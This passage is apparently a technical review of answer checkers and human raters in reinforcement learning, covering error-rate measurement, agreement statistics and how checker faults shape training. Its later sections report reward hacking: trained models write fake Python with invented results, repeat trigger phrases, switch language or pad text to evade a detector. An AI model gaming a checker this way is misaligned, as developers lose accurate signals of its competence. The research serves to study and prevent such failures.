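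*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited these rejections. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer over 250,000 mathematics problems from a training set, four times each, and collected about 226,000 answers that a popular checker had marked wrong. Two language models then judged each one against the answer key and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models about only one. The true share could well be higher, because an answer counted only if both models accepted it.

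The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the paper's abstract can be read as describing all responses. The checker's false negative rate also depends on how many answers it accepted. Suppose everything it accepts is correct. If it accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and 38.5% of the other 300 are correct, it has rejected about 14% of the correct answers. If it accepts only 200 and 38.5% of the other 800 are correct, it has rejected about 61% of the correct answers.

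The most common cause of disagreement was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to recheck rejected answers.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured the same weakness without a judge by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite must be wrong. Xin tested four checkers, two of which are the Math-Verify library with different settings.

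| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage checker: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading the typesetting language LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

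The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so you can't tell much about which answers will earn a reward from the library's name alone. The three-stage checker never rejected a correct answer that it could process. It failed only by returning no verdict on some inputs, but a training program that treats a missing verdict as a zero would still penalize correct answers.

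These figures are not error rates for training, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it was meant to handle, so the sets differ somewhat. But the test needs no human labels and runs on ordinary processors, and most of the faults it exposed look easy to fix. Running it on a checker's exact settings before training would be sensible.

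The test also showed that the three-stage checker accepts some wrong answers, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. This tolerance would be reasonable for a measured length but not for a counting problem, where 10,001 is wrong if the correct count is 10,000.

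### Right answers with bad reasons

People may also reject an answer that matches the key. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for the letter of a multiple-choice option and a brief justification. Human reviewers rated about 300 of the responses. A program that compared the chosen letter with the key agreed with the reviewers on whether the option was right in 98.1% of responses, but on whether the whole response was correct in only 85.6%. Most of the difference came from responses that chose the right option but gave a wrong justification.

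A better matcher would barely narrow this gap, because the program had identified the letters correctly. The researchers also tried a language model as a judge, but it was far too lenient. It marked 66.0% of the responses correct, compared with 37.9% for the reviewers, and accepted 55 in which the chosen option was wrong. Replacing a strict program with a model that reads the whole response can therefore replace one kind of error with another.

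When an answer checker accepts a final answer, it should be presumed right that the answer matches the key, unless it uses a loose numerical tolerance. A reviewer who objects to the reasoning may well be right too, but the objection matters only if the reward is meant to cover reasoning. When the checker rejects an answer, it should get very little benefit of the doubt, because a competent person who says that two expressions are equal can usually show it in a line of algebra.

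Some rejections, however, are deliberate. If the instructions require the final answer in a box, a correct answer outside the box breaks a rule, and the developer has to decide whether the reward should enforce that rule. Xin therefore kept such cases separate from errors.

### Claims, evidence and missing evidence

Retrieval checkers usually judge an answer claim by claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, built one named BAFE, which works as follows:

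1. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. The checker retrieves a Wikipedia page, and a language model judges whether the page supports each statement.
3. If the page does not support a statement, a model rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, and the checker runs one Google search on it.
4. A language model judges the statement against the search results. If they don't support it either, it counts as a factual error.

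Each step can make the checker disagree with a human reader. Splitting can produce a statement such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. The search can also miss the evidence. An older checker, FActScore, uses only one Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marked the true claim that Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported, because that fact is on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

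Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 statements from generated biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of statements. SAFE, which by default runs five Google searches per statement, agreed on 84%, and BAFE on 89%. Better access to evidence helps, but more searching does not always help, since BAFE searches less than SAFE. The researchers found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or distracting fragments. BAFE is their own system, and they tested all three on biographies, where most facts are easy to look up.

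In step 4, BAFE gives the same verdict to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which it found no evidence. A true statement about a village festival or an unpublished experiment may have no source online. A reward that treats every unsupported claim as false trains the policy to avoid such statements. This may be what the developer of an encyclopedia wants, but it is probably too strict for a general assistant. Separate verdicts for "contradicted" and "not found" would at least show which conflicts come from missing evidence.

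Evidence can also be out of date. If a minister resigned yesterday, a web page from last month still supports the old name, and a rater who read the morning news will disagree with the checker. The risk is greater when the evidence comes from a language model's memory, which stops at the model's training date. The system that Peng and colleagues built has this option. When a dispute is about a fact that can change, a sensible first step is to compare the date of the evidence with the date the question refers to.

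The people in this comparison could search as much as they liked. Raters with only a few minutes per answer may search less than the checker does, or rely on memory, and can easily miss a plausible but false date. If such a rater accepts a claim and the checker has found a page that contradicts it, the page deserves more weight than the rater's impression. Asking raters to record their sources makes it possible to tell a considered disagreement from a guess.

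A checker may also score a long answer lower than a reader would. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of various lengths and found that 94.5% of the statements were supported at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. A reward equal to the share of supported statements therefore favours short answers. Many readers would prefer the longer biography, which has a higher share of errors but also many more true facts. Neither verdict is mistaken, so the developer has to decide how to weigh an extra true fact against an extra false one.

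If a retrieval checker produces a passage, its judgment of whether the passage supports the claim should carry moderate weight, and anyone can test that judgment by reading the passage. If the checker finds nothing, its verdict on whether the claim is true should carry almost no weight, and a rater with a good source should overrule it.

### A strict checker that raters did not agree with

Even when raters and a checker have the same evidence, they can disagree about half the time. Sachin Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a checker for explanations of credit card recommendations. A separate program computes the recommendation, and a language model explains it in prose and lists the names, numbers and pieces of evidence it used. The checker doesn't search for evidence or read the prose; it only looks up each listed item in the program's output.

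Three raters judged whether each of 25 claims mentioned only names and numbers found in the evidence. The checker had passed 10 of these claims and rejected 15. On the 24 claims with a usable majority, the raters agreed with the checker 12 times. Cohen's kappa was 0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

All three raters disagreed with the checker on five claims. The checker rejected four that the raters accepted, mainly because the model had listed a number as 2400.0 where the evidence had 2400.00. The raters rejected the fifth because its prose used a phrase that was not in the evidence, but the checker accepted it because the model had listed nothing to check.

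These five claims account for five of the 12 disagreements, less than half, although Gupta writes that they account for most of the gap. If the checker had matched the raters on all five, agreement would have risen from 50% to about 71%. Some of the other seven disagreements may be due to the raters, since pairs of raters agreed with each other only 74% of the time on average.

The checker looked up listed items in the evidence while the raters read the prose, so the kappa of 0.02 does not show that the checker performs its own task badly. Its result should be the default for whether a listed item appears in the evidence, once it compares numbers by value. The raters' judgment should be the default for whether the prose is faithful to the evidence, because the checker does not process the prose.

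In a second study, three raters reviewed 25 claims that the checker had rejected for citing the wrong type of evidence, and the majority agreed with 22 of the rejections. One rater was more lenient and consistently accepted a record of final totals as support for a comparison between cards. That standard seems defensible, and adding more raters would not show whether the reward should use it.

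## Measuring how often each source is wrong

Inspecting single conflicts shows why a checker and its raters disagree. To decide how far to trust them, a developer also needs to measure the false positive and false negative rates of both before training starts. The developer collects outputs that the policy has written for its training prompts, then has the checker and a rater judge each one, without showing the rater the checker's verdict. Gupta and Joshi recommend using the policy's own outputs because a source's error rates depend on what it judges. Training changes those outputs, so the developer needs to repeat the measurement during the run.

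In a made-up batch of 1,000 outputs, 600 are correct. The checker accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones, while the raters accept 85% and 20%, so J is 0.8 for the checker and 0.65 for the raters. The checker therefore accepts 40 of the 400 wrong outputs. If the checker's and raters' errors are independent within the correct outputs and within the wrong ones, the raters accept 20% of those 40, so both accept 8 wrong outputs.

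| | All outputs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 467 | 459 | 8 |
| Only the checker accepts | 113 | 81 | 32 |
| Only the raters accept | 123 | 51 | 72 |
| Neither accepts | 297 | 9 | 288 |

The developer sees only the column of totals and has to estimate the other two.

### Why agreement does not show who is wrong

The checker and the raters agree on 764 of the 1,000 outputs, or 76.4%. The checker accepts 58% of all outputs and the raters accept 59%, so two sources that accepted outputs at random at those rates would agree 51.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

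$$\kappa = \frac{0.764 - 0.514}{1 - 0.514} \approx 0.51$$

Neither agreement nor kappa shows which source is better. If the raters and the checker swapped error rates, the 113 and the 123 in the table would trade places, but agreement and kappa would stay the same. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration warns makers of medical tests that a new test may agree poorly with an established one because it is worse or because it is better, and that agreement statistics can't show which.

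The agreement rate and kappa also depend on how many outputs are correct. On harder prompts, where only 200 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the same checker and raters, with the same error rates, would agree on 74.8% of outputs and have a kappa of 0.40. Comparing kappas from different sets of prompts therefore makes little sense.

Agreement can rise even when neither source has improved. Suppose the checker and the raters share 30 false positives instead of 8, perhaps because some wrong solutions both pass weak tests and read well. The checker still accepts 40 wrong outputs and the raters still accept 80, but they now agree more often.

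| | All outputs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 489 | 459 | 30 |
| Only the checker accepts | 91 | 81 | 10 |
| Only the raters accept | 101 | 51 | 50 |
| Neither accepts | 319 | 9 | 310 |

Agreement is now 80.8% and kappa is 0.60. A developer comparing the two batches would probably prefer this one, although the sources make just as many errors and more of those errors go undetected.

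Accuracy against a known answer is a better measure than agreement, but it can still overrate a lenient source. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate, even though its J would be 0. Reporting the two error rates separately is safer.

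### Judging only the conflicts

Expert time is expensive, and the obvious economy is to spend it where the sources disagree. The expert settles the conflicts, and the developer takes every agreed verdict as the truth. With the 30 shared false positives, this needs 192 expert judgments instead of 1,000. Even if the expert never makes a mistake, the result is badly wrong:

1. The developer counts all 489 outputs that both sources accept as correct, although 30 are wrong.
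2. The developer counts all 319 outputs that neither accepts as wrong, although 9 are correct.
3. The expert finds 132 correct outputs and 60 wrong ones among the conflicts.
4. The totals come to 621 "correct" outputs and 379 "wrong" ones.
5. The checker accepted only 10 of those 379, so its false positive rate looks like 2.6%. It is really 10%.

| | True rate | Conflicts only, independent errors | Conflicts only, 30 shared false positives |
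|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's false positive rate | 10% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Checker's false negative rate | 10% | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Raters' false positive rate | 20% | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| Raters' false negative rate | 15% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

This method underestimates every error rate because it never counts errors that the rater and the checker both make. The underestimate is small if their errors are independent but large if they tend to make the same ones. Those shared errors occur on the outputs that matter most for training, since a policy can earn reward for them from either source.

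The conflicts can show which source makes fewer mistakes, but not how many mistakes either one makes. The expert sides with the checker on 131 conflicts and with the raters on 61, a difference of 70. This equals the difference between their total errors in the batch, 100 for the checker and 170 for the raters, because errors they share cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other.

### The medical dispute over this method

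Medical statisticians call the procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It became popular for evaluating new tests for infections. Laboratories compared the new tests with cell culture, which misses some infections, so many apparent false positives were real infections. Retesting the conflicts looked like a fair way to give the new tests credit for detecting those infections.

*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) analyzes a real case in which 324 specimens were tested for chlamydia. An antigen test detected 87.0% of the infections found by culture. When a third test, PCR, settled the ten cases where the antigen test and culture disagreed, the figure rose to 92.3%. But PCR also found infections in two of the 294 specimens that were negative on both other tests. When a specimen was counted as infected if either culture or PCR was positive,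 the antigen test detected only 82.8% of infections. If PCR had found nine infections among those 294 specimens, the figure would have been 66.7%.

Alonzo and Pepe trace the first published concerns to a 1996 article by Alula Hadgu. Miller (1998) and others then showed that the method makes a new test look better than it is, even when the third test is perfect. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method unscientific as well as biased, because a new test should not help decide the truth against which it is scored. The FDA adds that even settling the conflicts by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because results can only move from disagreement to agreement.

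Green and colleagues (1998) defended the method. They found that its bias is sometimes smaller than the bias from treating culture as the truth, and that it estimates specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, reasonably well. Hadgu (2001) disputed this with a published example in which the overestimates were large enough to matter clinically. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, argued that either approach can be closer to the truth, depending on the case.

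The example with shared errors gives the defence some support. If the developer treats the raters as the truth, the checker appears to accept 91 of 410 wrong outputs, or 22%. That is 12 points too high, while the figure from judging the conflicts is about 7 points too low. But underestimating the checker's error rate seems more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer may put the checker straight into training instead of making repairs it may not need.

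Some laboratories still revise their figures this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that one agreement measure improved to 95.3% after the researchers investigated the discrepant results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more careful approach, in which the researchers also retested only the discrepant samples but reported the new results separately and did not reclassify anything.

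Some AI datasets use the same shortcut. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had two language models label 800 claims from peer reviews, with a person deciding only where the models disagreed. They then had two people independently label 300 of the claims, a step the shortcut omits. The original labels matched the human labels on 90.3% of those claims.

### Sampling all four cells

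The remedy is to get reference judgments from the agreements as well as the conflicts. It isn't necessary to judge every output. Hawkins and colleagues show how to judge a random sample from each of the four cells and then scale each result up to the size of its cell. For the checker's false positive rate, the estimate is

$$\frac{N_{11}w_{11} + N_{10}w_{10}}{N_{11}w_{11} + N_{10}w_{10} + N_{01}w_{01} + N_{00}w_{00}}$$

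where *N* is the number of outputs in a cell and *w* is the share of its sample that the reference judge finds wrong. The first subscript is 1 if the checker accepts, and the second is 1 if the raters accept.

In the example with shared errors, a developer might judge all 192 conflicts, 100 of the 489 outputs that both sources accept, and 100 of the 319 that neither accepts. About 6 of the first sample and 97 of the second would be wrong, which scales up to about 29 and 309 wrong outputs in the full groups. The conflicts contain another 60 wrong outputs, 10 of which the checker accepts. The checker would therefore accept about 39 of the 398 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of just under 10%.

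The scaling matters because the sample contains every conflict but only a fraction of the agreements. With scaling, the estimated share of correct outputs that the checker rejected is 10%. Pooling the 392 judgments without scaling would overstate it at 24% (54 of 229).

This estimate is still rough. With only 100 judgments of outputs that both sources accept, the estimated false positive rate for the checker could easily be five points too high or too low. About 250 judgments of these outputs would halve the margin of error. If false positives are the main worry, extra expert time is best spent on these outputs, even though they seem to need checking least.

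Sampling by cell can save a lot of work compared with plain random sampling. In a made-up medical example from Hawkins and colleagues, 800 reference tests, 200 from each cell, estimated a test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 reference tests on randomly chosen specimens. The saving depends on how well the two original verdicts separate the correct cases from the wrong ones.

### What counts as a reference judgment

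This method works only if the reference judgment is better than the sources it is used to score. If the reference judge is another hurried rater, the results measure only agreement with that rater. In that case, the FDA recommends giving the figures different names so that nobody mistakes them for measures of accuracy.

The judge should not see either source's verdict or know which cell an output came from. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form showed people the automated judge's verdict, which pulls their answers towards it.

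When no single judge is good enough, Alonzo and Pepe suggest a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several imperfect references and leaves out the source being tested. To measure how often a test suite is wrong, for example, a developer might count a patch as correct only if two experts accept it and it passes a separately written set of tests. The rule may be debatable, but it is explicit, and the suite's own results don't affect which patches count as correct.

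Checkers also time out, and raters sometimes answer "unsure". Dropping these cases would probably bias the results, since they tend to be difficult. The FDA suggests calculating the rates twice, once with the unclear results counted as acceptances and once as rejections. For a checker, it is often simpler to count a missing verdict the way the training program will.

### Planting outputs with known answers

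Developers can also mix in outputs whose correctness they already know, such as a reference solution rewritten in an equivalent form, which should pass, or one with a planted bug, which should fail. Xin's rewritten maths answers and the deliberately wrong patches in the *Arctic-SWE* audit are examples. These items need no new expert judgment, and developers can use them to measure the error rates of the checker and the raters separately. Raters must not be able to recognize the items, or they will judge them more carefully than usual.

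The samples need to be reasonably large. If a checker accepts 10 of 100 planted wrong outputs, its true acceptance rate for such outputs could be from about 5% to 17%. If it accepts none of them, the rate could still be nearly 4%.

A bigger difficulty is that planted errors may be easier to spot than the policy's own. When a study leaves out the difficult cases, a test looks better than it will be in use, which the FDA calls spectrum bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, but the researchers had made those answers by corrupting text. The same model rejected 39.2% of correct answers. The 2.0% figure is weak evidence of how often the model would accept a policy's own mistakes, which may be much more plausible.

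The policy's own outputs that experts have confirmed as wrong make better test items. Even these can miss errors that both raters and checkers overlook, if the experts reviewed only cases where the two disagreed. Planted items can catch gross faults with little effort, but they do not replace the sample from the four cells.

### Using the rates on new outputs

Once the checker's error rates are known, its verdicts on a new batch can be converted into an estimate of how many outputs are correct. The share of outputs it accepts, minus its false positive rate, is divided by its J. In the running example this gives

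$$\frac{0.58 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.60$$

which is the true share. But the division by J also magnifies any mistake in the measured rates, and the weaker the source, the more it does so. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the rates for a film dataset rested on just three labels, and three of the four corrected results came out below zero.

Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's error rates with the number needed to check a random sample of answers directly. Measuring the judge took fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and answering model on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, measuring the judge would have taken about four times as many labels as checking answers directly. These calculations were idealized, but they suggest that a developer who only wants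 to know how often the policy is right would often do better to check a sample of its outputs.

### Estimating error rates without a reference

Latent class models estimate error rates from the verdicts alone. They treat the truth about each output as a hidden (latent) variable and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes its use with language model judges. A typical procedure is:

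1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each source's error rates against it.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output is correct.
4. Re-estimate the rates, counting each output as partly correct and partly wrong according to its probability, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{verdicts}) = \frac{p\prod_k a_k}{p\prod_k a_k + (1-p)\prod_k b_k}$$

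where *p* is the share of outputs that are correct, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the probabilities of source *k*'s verdict if the output is correct and if it is wrong. For an output that only the checker accepts in the first table, this gives 81 out of 113, or 72%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the sources err independently. The model also needs at least as many independent numbers as unknowns. Two sources and one batch give three independent numbers, because the four cells have to add up to the total, but there are five unknowns: the share of correct outputs and two error rates for each source. Adding a third source solves this. Hui and Walter (1980) solved it by applying two sources to two groups of items with different shares of correct ones, which gives six numbers and six unknowns if each source has the same error rates in both groups.

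The original batch and the harder batch with 200 correct outputs meet these conditions. If errors are independent, Hui and Walter's method recovers all four error rates exactly. But if the two sources jointly accept 7.5% of the wrong outputs in both batches (30 in 400), the method estimates a false positive rate of 1.5% for the checker and 13.1% for the raters, when the true rates are 10% and 20%. These estimates are even less accurate than those from judging only the conflicts. The model still fits the counts perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the verdicts alone.

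Two independent sources would rarely accept the same wrong output, so a model that assumes independence counts most shared false positives as correct outputs. Alonzo and Pepe give an extreme case in which three medical tests each miss the same 20% of infected patients. Because the tests never disagree, the model wrongly rates them as accurate.

Errors from different sources are often not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language model judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Repeated answers from one model do not count as separate sources either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that such answers about the same item are strongly correlated, and showed that this correlation makes an ordinary latent class model biased and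 overconfident. A human rater and a test suite work so differently that their errors may overlap less, but both can still misjudge a difficult output.

Differences in difficulty can also violate Hui and Walter's assumption that each source has the same error rates in both groups. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. With a checker like that, it would be a bad idea to split a batch into easy and hard prompts, which is the most obvious way to get two groups. And if quality is a matter of degree, as it usually is with readable code or helpful prose, a model with a few fixed classes is wrong. *AGORA* (2026) shows that extra data then brings the estimates closer to the best-fitting version of that wrong model.

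More elaborate models allow for correlated errors, but they need assumptions about the correlation that may be impossible to test from the verdicts. The FDA notes that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different error rates, and recommends reporting the whole range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if errors may depend on one another in any way, the verdicts are compatible with any share of correct outputs from 0% to 100%, however many judges there are.

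Reference judgments narrow that range. If they show that the checker accepts at least 90% of correct outputs and rejects at least 90% of wrong ones, then, because it accepted 580 outputs, between 53% and 64% of the batch must be correct, whatever errors the raters make.

A small reference sample can also reveal a bad latent class estimate. With the shared errors, Hui and Walter's method implies that fewer than one of the 489 outputs accepted by both sources is wrong, but an expert who judged 100 of those outputs would find about six wrong.

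## What a model learns from a checker's errors

The effect of a checker's errors on what a policy learns depends on their pattern as well as their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if the policy can learn to produce wrong outputs that the checker accepts, training can stall or even destroy abilities the policy had at the start.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Errors are random if the checker's chance of making one depends only on whether the output is correct. Gupta and Joshi give a short derivation of their effect. Let *r*\* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the reward the checker gives. A wrong output earns a reward with probability FPR. A correct one earns it with probability 1 − FNR, which equals FPR + J. One line covers both cases:

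$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

If a share *c* of a group's outputs is correct, the expected group average is FPR + J*c*. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, which leaves

$$J\,(r^* - c)$$

Subtracting the group average cancels the false positive rate, which is added to every output's expected reward. What remains is J(*r*\* − *c*), where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, *r*\* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the fraction of the group that is correct. A perfect checker would leave *r*\* − *c*, so random errors multiply the signal by J. For example, suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and half the group is correct. A correct output's expected reward is then 0.4 above the group average, compared with 0.5 for a perfect checker.

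GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. In a large group, the average advantage of correct outputs is therefore J/σ higher than that of wrong ones, where J is the checker's acceptance rate for correct outputs minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The value of σ depends on the share of outputs the checker accepts.

### Learning, drifting and unlearning

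Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict the course of a whole training run. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, their simplest model is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.
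- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

The size of J affects only the speed of training. With a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. However, a policy that never answers a prompt correctly has no correct answers to reinforce, so it makes no progress whatever J is.

Researchers tested the effect of checker errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Each figure is an average of five runs.

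| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results move in the predicted directions, but the damage at J = −0.1 looks disproportionately large. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers that hit the length limit and automatically score zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

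The table is weaker evidence that noise affects only the speed of learning, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisier ones still behind. Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where the runs would have ended. And their theory predicts equal endpoints only if training has no drift penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

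At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation may explain why. For a prompt that the model gets right 13% of the time, with groups of eight outputs, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by about 0.75 if the checker makes only false negatives, and by about 0.60 if it makes only false positives. If the model gets the prompt right 87% of the time, the two figures swap. Which kind of error does more harm may therefore depend on how good the model already is.

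This could help explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found instead that false negatives did harm faster. The paper used two small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The explanation would work if the models got most of them right during much of training.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

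Real checkers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of output. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately building them into a checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so they always knew the true answer. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with each kind of error, then tested them on 500 new problems.

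| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
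| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did fairly little harm, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could change its format and then learn normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved, but only because they could get around the error. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn anything from that subject.

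Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted answers close to the true value, nearly every output was earning a reward by about step 50. All the advantages were then close to zero, and learning stopped. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau.

With the "python" error, accuracy collapsed. The models wrote imitation Python code and made up its output, such as −33.05 for a sum that equals 79.637, rather than just adding the word to good answers. Qwen finished at 85.6% when trained with a correct checker and at 0.6% in a separate run with the faulty one. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a fall from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the faulty run started from about 20%. The collapse is still striking, because at the start few outputs contained the word and the checker's false positive rate was very low.

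The sign of J doesn't predict this collapse. The checker accepted every correct answer, so its false negative rate was zero and J could not fall below zero. On Rad and colleagues' account, training should therefore have helped or, at worst, done nothing. But they assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. Here, wrong answers containing "python" received the same reward as correct ones and were evidently easier to learn, so they replaced the correct answers.

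A checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted answers near the true value so that it accepted them on only one side, either above or below. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward consistently pushed them towards answers that were too high or too low.

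### Conditional advantage

To explain why "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*, a feature that makes the checker accept an output:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

*S*ₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and *A*\* is the advantage each output would get from a perfect checker. For example, if two of four outputs are correct, their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one correct output and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage averages +1, −1 and −1, which gives −1/3. A negative value means outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than average, so rewarding the trigger pushes the model toward worse outputs.

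They then did 51 more training runs, each with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
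| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with good answers spread along with them. Soon nearly every answer earned a reward, and accuracy reached a plateau. The other two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage but very different results. "Let me verify" was fairly rare and died out while the model learned to answer correctly without it. "Reason step by" was twice as common, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. A trigger's starting frequency therefore matters as well as its conditional advantage, though these two frequencies don't establish a general threshold.

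A checker error that ruins one model can leave another unharmed. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" on these problems, so it trained normally. When the "python" error worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it, presumably because a correct answer earned a reward every time. The main results held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

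A developer can estimate conditional advantage before training from a sample of reference judgments, if the sample includes several outputs for each prompt. The developer would look for features that the false positives share, then check how common those features are and whether outputs with them are usually right. This method only works for features that somebody notices.

### Exploitable errors in real checkers

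Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, but policies also find faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. The policy ended up outputting "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Other false positives do little harm. In one study from the survey, weak tests for simple Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently learned no general way to write wrong programs that passed the tests.

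Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They report that random errors mostly cause delay, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger gradually lower accuracy or stay contained. The evidence from planted errors supports this conclusion well, but the conclusion is harder to apply to a real checker because whether a policy can trigger an error may become clear only during training. A weaker policy may be safe simply because it can't produce the trigger.

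### Why studies disagree about noise

Some studies conclude that training tolerates a great deal of error, while others call noisy data destructive. They mostly tested different kinds of error.

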